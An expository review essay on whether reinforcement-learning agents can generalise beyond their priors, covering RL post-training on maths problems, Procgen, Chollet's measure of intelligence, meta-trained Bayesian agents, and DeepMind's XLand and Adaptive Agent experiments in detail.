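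The best evidence on how far agents get beyond their priors comes from mathematics, where a language model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a dispute over whether such training gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it more reliable at what it could already do. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) split 30 competition problems by how often the starting model solved them. Training greatly improved the model's success rate on the easy problems, but the rate stayed at zero on most of those it had failed in all 32 attempts. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports the same pattern. Training on the hard problems alone did widen the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts, but the model gradually forgot how to solve some easy ones.

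*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) traces the difficulty to sampling. If a model solves a problem a few percent of the time, a batch of sixteen attempts contains a success less than half the time, so training often has nothing to reinforce. The success rate rose from 10% to 28% on 60 hard problems that training returned to, but didn't change on 293 others. Showing the model a teacher's derivation worked much better, raising the success rate on the problems it covered from 12% to 59%, though again it didn't help with similar problems.

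Reinforcement learning can sometimes exceed this limit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that ordinary training enabled a model to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, though it later lost the ability to solve some of them. In *MATH-Beyond* (2025), reinforcement learning only modestly expanded the range of problems models could solve, while models that copied a stronger model's reasoning did better. The starting models could evidently learn to solve such problems, but they rarely found solutions through their own exploration.

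These results show that a prior leaves gaps and that current methods are poor at filling them, which is a reason to explore more deliberately. They don't support starting from scratch, because a network with random weights would fail every problem, however many attempts it was allowed. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) proposes more deliberate exploration by rewarding answers unlike those the model has already given. It also notes that agents have quickly learned complex behaviour from scratch in other settings, but suggests that pretrained knowledge may be the key to exploring efficiently.

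A more serious objection is that human data harms the way a model learns. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested language models on simple algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning was overfitted to their training data. They blame this on language models learning reasoning and knowledge together, and want reward-based training to come first. Karpathy wants language models to come first, but he has some sympathy with this view. He thinks agents rely too much on what they remember and would do better with less of it, and he hopes to reduce a model to a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies.

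The first AlphaGo learned from records of expert games before it played against itself, and AlphaZero later did without them. This is a good precedent for expecting human data to become unnecessary, but Go never had the exploration problem. When two random players meet, one of them still wins, so even the first game provides a reward. In most tasks, random actions rarely succeed, so an agent that starts without human data gets little reward to learn from.

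### Success inside the simulator

Even an agent that finds plenty of rewards may learn only how to earn them in its own simulator. Much of the evidence for this doubt comes from arcade games. In the Procgen experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, agents needed thousands of training levels to generalise to test levels that differed very little from them, since the same generator produced both.

Other Procgen results give more support to training on a broad range of levels. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels improved the agents' scores on the training levels too, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues think the varied levels act as a curriculum, because an agent that learns something general on an easy level can use it on a hard one. Larger networks also learned faster and did better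 on new levels, while a small network of a type common in Atari research almost completely failed to train. Some of the failure to generalise may therefore have come from networks that were too small.

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Tom Silver and colleagues (2017) tried a more drastic change. They trained a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, A3C, on Breakout, the Atari game in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, then altered the game without training the agent further. Raising the paddle by a few pixels was enough to make the agent play poorly. It averaged 0.6 points from the screen image alone and about 11 when it also received labels for the objects. With a wall in the middle of the screen, it scored between 8 and 10. Their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect and plans with them, scored 41 with the raised paddle and 35 with the wall.

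They also trained both systems on bricks whose colour determined whether hitting them gained or lost a point. In training the bad bricks were scattered at random, but in the test the good bricks filled one half of the screen and the bad ones the other. A player who understood the colours would aim for the good half. Their system did, while A3C showed no preference.

These failures are striking, but the comparison favoured the new system. It received the scene already divided into objects, and its design assumes that objects affect one another by simple rules, which is true of Breakout. Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on the unaltered game, so we can't tell how far its score fell. More importantly, A3C had trained on only one layout, so nothing in its training required it to handle a paddle placed elsewhere.

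This matters because the SIMA Team cite the experiment in *SIMA 2*, where they write that early agents trained from scratch largely failed to generalise. They say researchers responded by adding pretrained vision, then pretrained word representations, and finally whole pretrained models. This history is accurate, but the early agents lacked both human data and varied training, so their failures don't show which they needed more.

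### Whether practice can buy intelligence

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), argues that high scores would prove little even if agents stopped failing in this way. He imagines a program with a giant table of game situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and takes the action listed there. Given unlimited play to fill the table, it could "solve" any video game. More entries would keep raising its score without making it any better at handling situations truly unlike those in the table.

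Chollet concludes that skill is evidence of intelligence only if one knows how much practice and built-in knowledge produced it. People who play chess well must have learned it in a limited time with a general-purpose mind, so their skill is evidence of what that mind can do. A program can reach the same skill through unlimited practice or knowledge that its designers put in. He would therefore measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new task is. His example of skill gained through practice on a huge scale is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play. Ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of getting access to it. It had also learned a version of the game with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

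Chollet uses the term local generalisation for success on new samples from a familiar source, and he includes unseen game levels in this category. He adds that a level can be new to the agent but not to its developers, who have the generator and can produce as many similar levels as they like for practice. He therefore wants tests that neither the agent nor its developers have seen.

The lookup table is a useful warning that an agent may have only memorised its tasks, but it is a poor model of what agents have to do in large task spaces. A table needs an entry close to every situation, and the number of situations multiplies with every object, wall and goal that can vary. In a large enough task space, no amount of practice could fill the table, so an agent that still succeeds must be using regularities instead of stored cases. A score on tasks from the same generator can't show how far those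 regularities extend.

Chollet's argument applies equally to agents that start from human data. If a model has read millions of pages about a game, its skill comes from prior knowledge instead of practice, and is also weak evidence of general ability. By his standard, an agent that adapts to an unfamiliar task within a few attempts would be much better evidence, whether it started from human data or in simulation.

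### What a meta-trained agent learns

Researchers can train for that kind of adaptation directly through meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks to learn a learning algorithm, as Clune recommends. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, studied what agents with memory learn to do under such training. They used 14 tasks simple enough for mathematicians to work out the best possible behaviour. In ten tasks the agent predicted the next observation in a sequence, such as the next toss of a biased coin, and in the other four it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

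The best possible learner is Bayesian. It starts with a prior p(θ), which gives the probability of each task θ before it has seen anything, and updates it as the data come in:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

It then chooses the actions with the highest average reward over the tasks that remain plausible. For a meta-trained agent, p(θ) is the distribution of training tasks. If every possible bias of a coin is equally common in training, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), so after ten heads in a row the agent predicts another with probability 11/12.

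The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learner on all 14 tasks. To compare their internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues trained other networks to translate between a trained network's memory and the ideal learner's running record. The ideal learner could reproduce the trained network's behaviour well, but the translation worked less well in the other direction, probably because the trained networks kept unnecessary details. For example, a trained network may remember heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although the ideal learner treats them as the same evidence.

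This is good news for anyone who wants agents to learn during a test, but it also makes the doubt about simulators more precise. Suppose that nearly all the coins in training are close to fair, with biases distributed as if the agent had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. After ten heads in a row, the ideal learner gives the next head a probability of only 60/110, or about 55%. That is the right answer for the coins it trained on. If it is given a coin with two heads, it will adjust slowly because of the training distribution, not because of a flaw in how it learns. If training had excluded two-headed coins, their prior probability would be zero, and no run of heads could raise it.

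Such an agent would also fail to notice when it lacked the knowledge to cope. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew exactly how uncertain they were. A person might slow down in an unfamiliar kitchen, but this agent would carry on as usual. The paper also describes changes to meta-training that made agents respond to their own lack of knowledge in simple decision problems.

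Mikulik and colleagues caution that their result holds only when the network is capable of the best policy and training reaches it. In more complex worlds either condition may fail, and the agent will then follow a worse policy that nobody has characterised. Such an agent might also generalise in helpful ways that the theory doesn't predict.

### If the training distribution becomes vast

The natural response is to train on so many tasks that almost nothing lies outside the distribution. An ideal learner would still need little information to identify which task it faces. Picking out one of a million equally likely tasks takes about 20 bits, the equivalent of 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, and one of a billion takes only about 30.

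But each failure in the ten-choice game gives the agent almost none of those bits, because it rules out only one of 10¹³ sequences. If the training distribution treated all the sequences as equally likely, even an ideal learner would have to try them nearly at random, so the exploration problem would just have moved from training to the test. A vast distribution helps only if its tasks have enough in common that experience of some makes success at others more likely.

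Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, by which any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Practice on an unlimited and unbiased range of tasks would therefore teach an agent nothing useful. Learning is possible because the real world presents only a tiny and very regular part of that range. Human text reflects this part because people wrote it while living in the real world. A generator of simulated worlds contains only what its designers put in, however many worlds it makes, and Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis implies that something important will always be missing.

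Still, training need not cover everything an agent will later do. Chollet himself points out that human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna but can also swim across lakes and climb Everest. He thinks human minds are general in the same limited way. Humans did not evolve to do accountancy, but the abilities they did evolve are enough for it. Training in a simulator might work similarly if the tasks required abilities that are useful elsewhere, such as running experiments or revising a plan, even if the simulated objects resembled nothing in an office. Neither the results from Procgen's single-game agents nor a theory of ideal behaviour on the training distribution can settle whether this happens.

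Most of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can address. One is whether an agent with no human data can reach difficult rewards if its tasks arrive in a good order, or whether it needs a prior first. Another is whether an agent that does start from human data can overcome the habits it learned from that data through later training. Experiments could also test whether a wider range of tasks produces skill beyond the generator that made them, and whether an agent that succeeds at something new has learned during the test or only recognised a variation on its training. The remaining questions are whether anyone can keep generating tasks that are both learnable and enough like the work people do, and whether the whole process would cost less than using what people have already written and recorded.

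## XLand: training one agent on hundreds of thousands of generated games

In 2021 DeepMind used XLand to test whether an agent with no human data could become good at a huge range of games if a program kept choosing suitable tasks for it. Stooke and colleagues trained a neural network on generated games, then scored it on games it had never played. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last round of training played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 200 billion steps. At 900 steps every two minutes, that is roughly 850 years of play. The agent is now mostly of historical interest, but DeepMind reused several of the training methods in its later Adaptive Agent.

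### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. The world is the landscape plus the starting positions of everything in it. Even a nine-by-nine-tile landscape has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other makes an object or a player vanish for three seconds and then reappear at its starting position.

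Many of the worlds came from a separate process in which an agent practised finding a single object. The agent began in an open room, and a program built up a collection of rooms by repeatedly making small random changes to existing ones. The program added a changed room to the collection if the agent reached the object in at least one of 100 attempts but fewer than half. As the agent improved, the collection filled with rooms that had long routes, forks and narrow ledges.

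The agent's best strategy can depend on its co-players, even when the world and goals stay the same. Suppose two players each want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the other player grabs the purple one and runs, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the other player attacks on sight, the agent may do better to stay hidden or strike first. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it has, because each player sees only its own goal.

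The designers built goals from four relations: being near something, being on a floor, seeing something and holding something. Applied to nine kinds of object, two players and five floor colours, these give 212 basic statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere", and a goal can also require that a statement be false. Statements joined by "and" form an option, and a goal is one or more options joined by "or". In the test games, a goal had at most three options of at most three statements each. The reward at each step is:

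r = max over options of (min over the statements in that option)

Each statement counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so the minimum is 1 only when every statement in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option succeeds. One of Stooke and colleagues' examples is the goal "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it". It could play out like this:

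| What happens | I hold purple | I am near yellow | I see opponent | Opponent isn't holding yellow | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stands by the yellow sphere with the opponent in view | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere and stays close | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent picks up a purple sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

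An agent that keeps at least one option satisfied for 600 of the 900 steps scores 600. Familiar games can be expressed in the same language. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. In Capture the Flag, each player's goal is to have both cubes on its own floor.

With three options of three statements each, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games, so 700,000 is a tiny fraction of them. Random sampling would have given a poor mixture, because it almost never produces a game in which one player's success always rules out the other's. The generator therefore starts with a random game and makes small edits until the game has the required degree of rivalry.

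### The network and its learning algorithm

At each step the agent receives a small colour image, some information about any object it is holding, and its goal. It chooses among 2,100 combinations of moving, turning, grabbing and using its gadget. The learning algorithm, V-MPO, takes a batch of recent play and keeps the half of the steps that turned out best compared with the network's predictions. It makes the actions taken in those steps more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update.

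The network's design makes use of a simple fact about "or". Adding an option to a goal can't lower the best possible score, because a player can always ignore the new option:

V\*(A or B) ≥ the larger of V\*(A) and V\*(B)

V\* is the expected return of the best possible policy. The goal-attention network (GOAT) predicts a return for the whole goal and for each option separately. If the predicted return is higher for one option than for the whole goal, the agent acts as if that option were its only goal. In one test, the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor, which would have satisfied one of its three options. On the way it saw a yellow sphere, and its predicted return for another option, putting the pyramid near that sphere, rose sharply. The agent changed course and put the pyramid near the sphere.

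The part of the network that stores what the agent has seen does not receive the goal, which enters at a later stage. This may be why the agent coped well when researchers changed its goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. Across 500 simple tasks, it scored almost exactly as well as an agent whose memory was wiped when the goal changed.

The agent didn't receive its reward as an input, so it had to work out from the image whether it had succeeded. To help with this, another part of the network learned to predict which of the goal's statements were currently true, using correct answers that the simulator supplied during training. The agent therefore learned from these answers as well as from reward, but without human examples.

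### Three tests for a training task

Most randomly generated tasks are useless to a given agent because they are either too hard or too easy. Before admitting a task to training, the program therefore has the agent play it ten times and has a player that acts at random do the same. The task must pass three tests, which look like this with the sample thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give:

- The random player's average return is below 5, which removes tasks that need no skill.
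- The agent beats the random player by more than 2 in over 90% of episodes. With ten episodes, that means all ten. This removes tasks that are still too hard.
- The agent scores above 450 in fewer than 10% of episodes, which here means in none. This removes tasks it has already mastered.

Suppose the generator proposes a room where the sphere lies beside the starting point. The random player reaches it often enough to earn an average of 60, so the task is rejected. In a large maze, the agent finds the sphere in six episodes and earns nothing in the other four, so the task fails the second test. In a smaller maze, the agent earns between 20 and 300 in every episode and the random player earns nothing, so the agent trains on the task. Once the agent improves enough to earn 500 in a single episode, the task no longer qualifies.

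These sample thresholds are quite conservative. They exclude the large maze, although an agent that succeeds there six times in ten would still have plenty to learn from it. They also wouldn't work at the start of training, when the agent acts almost at random and can't beat a random player ten times out of ten. Suitable thresholds depend on the agent's progress, so the team didn't fix them by hand.

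Instead they used population-based training, in which several agents learn in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. Every 100 million steps, the program compares agents on a set of validation tasks. If one clearly outperforms another, the program copies the stronger agent's network and settings over the weaker one's, then changes some of the settings slightly at random. Thresholds that produce good agents spread through the population, so the researchers didn't have to know in advance how hard the tasks should be.

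### Five generations

The team trained five populations of agents one after another. Each new generation learned partly by distillation, which means it was trained to match the action probabilities of the previous generation's best agent. Distillation lasted for the first 4 billion steps and applied only when the new agent wasn't already being rewarded, so the agent got help finding rewards but could still discover better ways of keeping them. The best agent of each generation also became a co-player for later ones, which gave them stronger opponents.

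The first generation had no teacher and faced the exploration problem directly. Ordinary reward made this worse, because an agent that can't see its reward may already be receiving it. Moving objects might end that reward, so the safest policy may be to leave them alone.

For the first two generations, the team therefore replaced the reward with one they called self reward-play:

r′ = |current reward − previous reward|

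If the goal is to be near a sphere, the agent earns 1 for arriving and 1 for leaving, but nothing for standing still. It earns most by repeatedly achieving and undoing the goal as quickly as it can. These agents became good at finding rewards but bad at keeping them. The last three generations went back to the ordinary reward.

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the training method to test how much each contributed. With task selection and self reward-play, newly started agents scored in 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Removing either one reduced this considerably, and agents with neither learned nothing useful. In a later experiment that resembled the third generation, removing population-based training cut the score by about 20%, and also replacing the goal-attention network with a simpler one cut it by about another 30%. Removing task selection alone cut it by about 65%.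 This score reflects how well the agent does on its weaker games, so it shows the benefits for breadth more than for peak performance.

This answers part of the exploration argument for human data, since a good choice of tasks and a reward for changing things were enough for agents to start learning from random weights. The size of the task space did little by itself. Without these methods, agents learned almost nothing, even with the same billions of games available. The section on where useful tasks come from discusses why some ways of choosing tasks work better than others.

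### Why an average score misleads

XLand's games have very different maximum scores. A player that starts beside its target can earn almost 900, while 20 may be a good score for one that has to take a cube from a strong opponent. Suppose half the games are of each kind. An agent that scores 800 on the easy games and 0 on the hard ones averages 400. Another that scores 600 and 15 averages about 308, although it is the only one of the two that can play both kinds.

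Dividing each score by the best known score for that game fixes this, but an average can still hide failures. An agent that gets 100% on 85 games and 0% on 15 averages 85%. An agent that gets 80% on all 100 has a lower average but never fails.

Stooke and colleagues therefore sorted each agent's normalised scores from worst to best and read off percentiles. An agent's 10th percentile is the score it matches or beats in about 90% of games. Here it is 0% for the first agent and 80% for the second. They counted one agent as better than another only if it scored at least as high at every percentile up to the 50th and higher at one or more. By this rule neither agent is better, because the first has a lower 10th percentile but a higher median. Percentiles above the 50th don't count, so high scores in a minority of games can't make up for failure in others.

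The "best known score" comes from other trained agents. For each goal, the team estimated the score that the best mixture of the available agents could guarantee, and set that to 100%. A normalised score of 112% therefore means that the agent scored 12% above that estimate. The team didn't know the best possible score and used no human scores, so a person might do better than the agent.

This also affects comparisons between kinds of game. The final agent's normalised scores were higher in competitive games and in games whose goals involved many statements, which means it improved most over the reference agents there. This could be partly because the reference agents were weak at those games.

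### Results on games it had never played

The main test set paired each of 1,678 combinations of a world and a game with seven co-players in turn, making 11,746 tasks. One co-player stood still, one acted at random, and the other five were agents from earlier stages of the project. The team kept all the test worlds and games out of training, along with versions of the games that differed only in object colours.

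| | Tasks with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two generations | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After five generations | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The later generations found rewards in only a few more tasks, but they became much better at the ones they could already do. A task counts in the first column if the agent is rewarded on just one step out of 900, so the 95% is weak evidence of skill. The 82% is more impressive, because it means the agent came close to the reference agents or beat them in the great majority of games.

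Most of the remaining 5% were tasks in which the agent had to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The team judged that a person couldn't do these either, since the other player had no reason to cooperate. Another task was impossible because a physics bug had put the object out of reach. With these tasks removed, the agent earned some reward in every remaining task.

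The agent did less well on the 42 tasks that the team designed by hand, many of which were unlike anything the generator would normally produce. It earned a reward in 36 of them, including Capture the Flag and both sides of hide and seek. Its average score across all 42 was 585 out of 900. One of its six failures was a search task in which it could see the cube but had to take an indirect route to it, which a person could probably do.

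The team also used hide and seek to track how the agent's skill developed. They saved 13 copies of the last generation's agent during training and played them against one another. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, although the agent had never trained on the game or against these copies. In a version of Chicken, a game where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, the agent became more cooperative towards copies of itself as training went on, but it was more domineering towards earlier, weaker copies.

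### Building a ramp and sorting cubes

The result that attracted the most attention was apparent tool use. The team put a purple pyramid on a high floor with no ramp to it. The agent had never faced this situation, because the generator always kept the playable area connected. It looked around for a way up and began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

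In another test, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it found a correct arrangement, looked it over and stopped.

DeepMind cautioned that behaviours like these, which could be read as planning, "often appear to be accidental", although they occurred consistently. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may throw objects around whenever it doesn't know what to do. This habit could have come from self reward-play, which rewarded the first two generations for changing things until the goal was met. Later generations may have inherited it through distillation. The cube task, too, requires only persistent shuffling and the ability to recognise success.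 Recognising success from an image is a real skill, and the team found clear signs of it in the network's internal activity, but the network had also been trained on labels from the simulator for almost exactly that judgement.

It is also unclear how often the agent managed to build a ramp. *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, a discussion forum post, pointed out a conflict in the published results. In the table of hand-made tasks, the agent earned nothing on "Tool Use Climb 1", in which it has to use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. Yet the videos show it doing this in several ways. The table could be wrong, or the videos could show a different level. The videos show that the agent could build a ramp, but without a success rate for the filmed task, they don't show that it did so reliably.

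### Chasms, towers and a player to lead

The agent's failures show more clearly what it had learned about ramps. It never reached a target several floors up when each floor needed its own ramp. A random throw may produce one ramp, but random throws are unlikely to produce several in the right order. This problem is common when a reward comes only after a long series of choices.

In other tasks, the agent had to build a bridge across a chasm to reach its target. It earned some reward when the gap was narrow but none when it was wider. The agent tended to walk into the chasm, where it stayed for the rest of the episode. Training worlds had no inescapable pits, and Stooke and colleagues concluded that agents seem to assume they can't get trapped. Like the coin-predicting learner that had never seen a two-headed coin, the agent had no reason to consider the possibility, and once it fell, it was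 too late to learn from the mistake.

The agent also failed to lead another player. In one hand-made task, the other player followed the agent, and the agent earned a reward when that player stood on a certain floor. The agent only had to walk there, but it never did. It couldn't see that the other player's goal was to stay close, so it would have had to learn this by moving around and noticing that the player followed. It didn't try this, although it had rearranged cubes for nearly a minute in another task.

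This failure also affects how to interpret the main results, because the test tasks that the team set aside as impossible were largely about controlling another player. Those tasks may well have been impossible with those co-players, but the agent couldn't do such a task even when it was easy.

### Half an hour of extra training

The team then fine-tuned the agent on several hand-made tasks separately, giving it 100 million more steps on each, or about 30 minutes of training. As a share of 900 points, the average scores were:

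| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task for 100 million steps | 9% |
| General agent, without extra training | 39% |
| General agent after 100 million extra steps | 77% |

A score of 900 is impossible on most of these tasks because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects, so 77% may be close to the best possible. The agents trained from scratch earned no reward on most tasks. On the easier of the two tasks about leading another player, the fine-tuned agent learned to lead its follower to the right floor.

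This is good evidence that the general training taught the agent something it could reuse. But the general agent had far more training in total, with 200 billion steps in its last generation alone, 2,000 times as many as the agents trained from scratch got. The gains also came from further training, so they don't show that the agent could adapt during a test, as DeepMind designed the Adaptive Agent to do.

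### How general the agent was

XLand shows competence across one task space, which is the most modest of the three levels of generality, but it is a strong result within that level. A single XLand network played thousands of unfamiliar games, whereas each Procgen agent learned one game. A lookup table like Chollet's couldn't do this, so the network must have learned to combine skills such as finding, carrying and blocking in ways its training hadn't covered.

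But the test games were new combinations of familiar parts. The agent had never played hide and seek, but it had often played games in which its goal was to see the other player. Every test used the same controls, physics and objects, and every goal came from the same 212 statements. The ramp is the best candidate for behaviour that goes beyond recombining these parts, since the generator never made a ramp necessary, but a few successes of unknown frequency are weak evidence. The games used for fine-tuning were also in XLand.

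It remains unknown whether the agent could have played a different kind of game, and testing this would have required changing the network. The agent received its goals as a grid of numbers representing XLand's own statements, although DeepMind described the goals as text. Because the reward depends only on the current state, those statements can't express an instruction such as "touch the sphere, then the cube".

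## Adaptive Agent: learning a new task within minutes

The original XLand agent got better at a particular game only if its designers resumed training it on that game. DeepMind designed its next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), to improve during the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023) describes how AdA learns an unfamiliar task within minutes by attempting it several times while its weights stay fixed. DeepMind trained AdA from scratch, so its ability to learn this way came from simulated tasks.

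### Rules the agent has to discover

AdA's simulator, XLand 2.0, keeps the landscapes and controls of the original and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the simulator removes the objects named in the condition and creates the ones on the list. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the sphere and the black cube are near each other.

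Goals are simpler than in the original XLand, usually a single relation such as holding a black cube, and the difficulty comes from the rules. To make a task, the generator picks a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that the agent has to trigger to get the objects it needs. A task can therefore require a sequence of actions, which the original XLand's goals couldn't express. The generator also adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules that can use up an essential object and produce something useless. Without dead ends, an agent could succeed by triggering every rule it came across.

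The generator then hides some of this information. It may hide a whole rule, one of the rule's objects, or the relation that triggers the rule. The system can produce more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

AdA gets several attempts, called trials, at each task. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the simulator puts every object back where it started. AdA's memory carries over between trials and resets only when a new task begins. In training, AdA got one to six consecutive trials on a task.

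### Three trials of one task

In a hand-made test task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. There are two hidden rules. One creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to create it. Suppose that a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid make the black cube, that a yellow sphere and a purple cube simply vanish, and that each trial has 300 steps. Three trials might go like this:

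| Trial | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experiment | AdA puts the sphere beside the purple cube. Both disappear, so the goal is now out of reach. | 0 |
| 2. Success | AdA tries the sphere with the pyramid instead. The black cube appears, and AdA is holding it by step 200. | 100 |
| 3. Refinement | AdA goes straight to the sphere and the pyramid, and is holding the black cube by step 80. | 220 |

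The objects and numbers here are invented, but Bauer and colleagues observed this pattern in many tasks. AdA tried combinations until it found the solution or reached a dead end, then carried out the solution more efficiently in later trials. Given eight trials at this task, AdA scored nearly as well on its last trial as an agent that had extra training on the test tasks.

AdA learned to behave like this because training maximised reward over all the trials together:

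J = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ) rᵢ,ₜ ]

Here rᵢ,ₜ is the reward at step t of trial i, Hᵢ is the total number of steps in earlier trials, and E is the average over training tasks and numbers of trials. An experiment that earns nothing in trial 1 can still raise J by leading to reward in trials 2 and 3. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to try such experiments and remember their results.

The weights come to encode a strategy of trying a pair, noting the result and avoiding pairs that failed, because this is useful in nearly every task. Storing one task's answer wouldn't be enough, since the next task has different hidden rules. Learning such a strategy is called meta-reinforcement learning, which Mikulik and colleagues had studied with coin tosses and slot machines. AdA applies it to problems for which nobody can calculate the ideal behaviour.

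Unlike the original XLand agent, AdA receives its last reward as an input, so it doesn't have to judge success from the image alone. It also receives the number of trials remaining, but it doesn't seem to use this information, since its score on the first trial was the same whether it had one trial or eight. An ideal learner with eight trials might give up some early reward to explore. Bauer and colleagues suggest that doing so may not be worthwhile in these tasks, or that training discouraged it by discounting later rewards.

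### Muesli, memory and a smaller teacher

AdA's learning algorithm is called Muesli. It trains the network to predict the rewards, future returns and action probabilities for the next few steps, and corrects these predictions against what happens. It then uses them to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better that action is than the policy's average, and adjusts the policy roughly as follows:

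new probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage)

Muesli keeps the advantage within limits so that one surprising result can't completely change the policy. For example, if the limits are −1 and 1, two equally likely actions with advantages at opposite limits get new target probabilities of 12% and 88%.

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a version of the transformer architecture used in language models. It stores its earlier internal activity and, at each new step, reads from the parts that are relevant. Each of its six layers can read activity from up to 300 steps back, and that activity already reflects earlier steps, so the memory has a theoretical reach of 1,800 steps. This equals four minutes of play, or six trials of the maximum length.

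The agent could not adapt without attention to particular past moments. A recurrent network of the same overall size, which must compress all its past input into one fixed-size state, failed to adapt. Adding attention to the recurrent network recovered most of the Transformer-XL's performance.

The largest networks also needed a teacher. Bauer and colleagues first trained a smaller agent from scratch, with 23 million transformer parameters. AdA's training then began with distillation, as in the original XLand work, using this agent as the teacher for 4 billion steps. With distillation, a network with 265 million transformer parameters was clearly better than one with 23 million, but it did much worse without it.

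Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's experience as part of the student's. This is probably because a network forms poor internal representations early in training and has trouble getting rid of them, whereas a new network can learn from the behaviour of a teacher that is already trained. The process uses no human data, but a large agent of this kind evidently couldn't learn well in one continuous run from random weights.

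AdA also depended on a program that chose suitable training tasks. The main agents used prioritised level replay, which returns to tasks where the agent still seems to have something to learn. Agents that trained on randomly chosen tasks scored far lower, both on their first attempt and after several.

### A thousand unseen tasks

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with landscapes and games that AdA hadn't trained on. To normalise the scores, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks and divided each score by the best that this copy achieved. They counted only the reward from the last trial, so a rising score means AdA did better after more practice.

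AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came from adding a second trial, but AdA kept improving up to 13 trials, even though it had never had more than six in training. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only on single attempts.

These gains are better evidence of learning than the original XLand results, because they came during the test. Some of what AdA remembered was probably the landscape, because objects return to the same places in each trial. Finding objects faster is also learning, but a simpler kind than working out a rule.

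A separate agent, trained partly on cooperative tasks, improved on almost 90% of two-player tasks. In one hand-made task, an opaque wall separates the players, and they must pass three objects over it in a particular order. Two copies of the agent did better on this task with more trials. On tasks that one player could in principle solve alone, two copies did much better than one copy paired with a player that acted at random. Some of that difference may come from the random player getting in the way or making the task unsolvable.

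### The comparison with people

To find out whether AdA adapts as quickly as people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 players for 30 hand-made tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the game's mechanics. Because players would remember a task they had already done, each person did each test task only once, with either one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

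Both AdA and the players improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players'. But how high the scores appear depends on how they are normalised. The standard method divides everyone's score by that of the further-trained copy of AdA. The players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues published a second version that divides AdA's scores by AdA's maximum and the players' scores by the players' maximum.

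This second method removes any difference in overall skill. If the players' median rose from 0.3 to 0.6 and AdA's from 0.45 to 0.9, both would be rescaled to rise from 0.5 to 1. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AdA needs about as many trials as people to improve, but it can't show which is better at the tasks.

AdA never trained on the hand-made tasks, but the researchers used scores on them to choose the training settings for their best agent. This weakens the result somewhat by Chollet's standard, which requires tests that the developers haven't seen. The 1,000 generated tasks are less open to this objection, although they resemble the training tasks more closely.

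People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In "Spacer Tool", the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The player has to push them with a third object, a technique that is very rarely useful in XLand's generated tasks. AdA solved "Small Workstation" when its rules were visible, while people failed, probably because the task requires very precise handling of eight objects on a high plateau.

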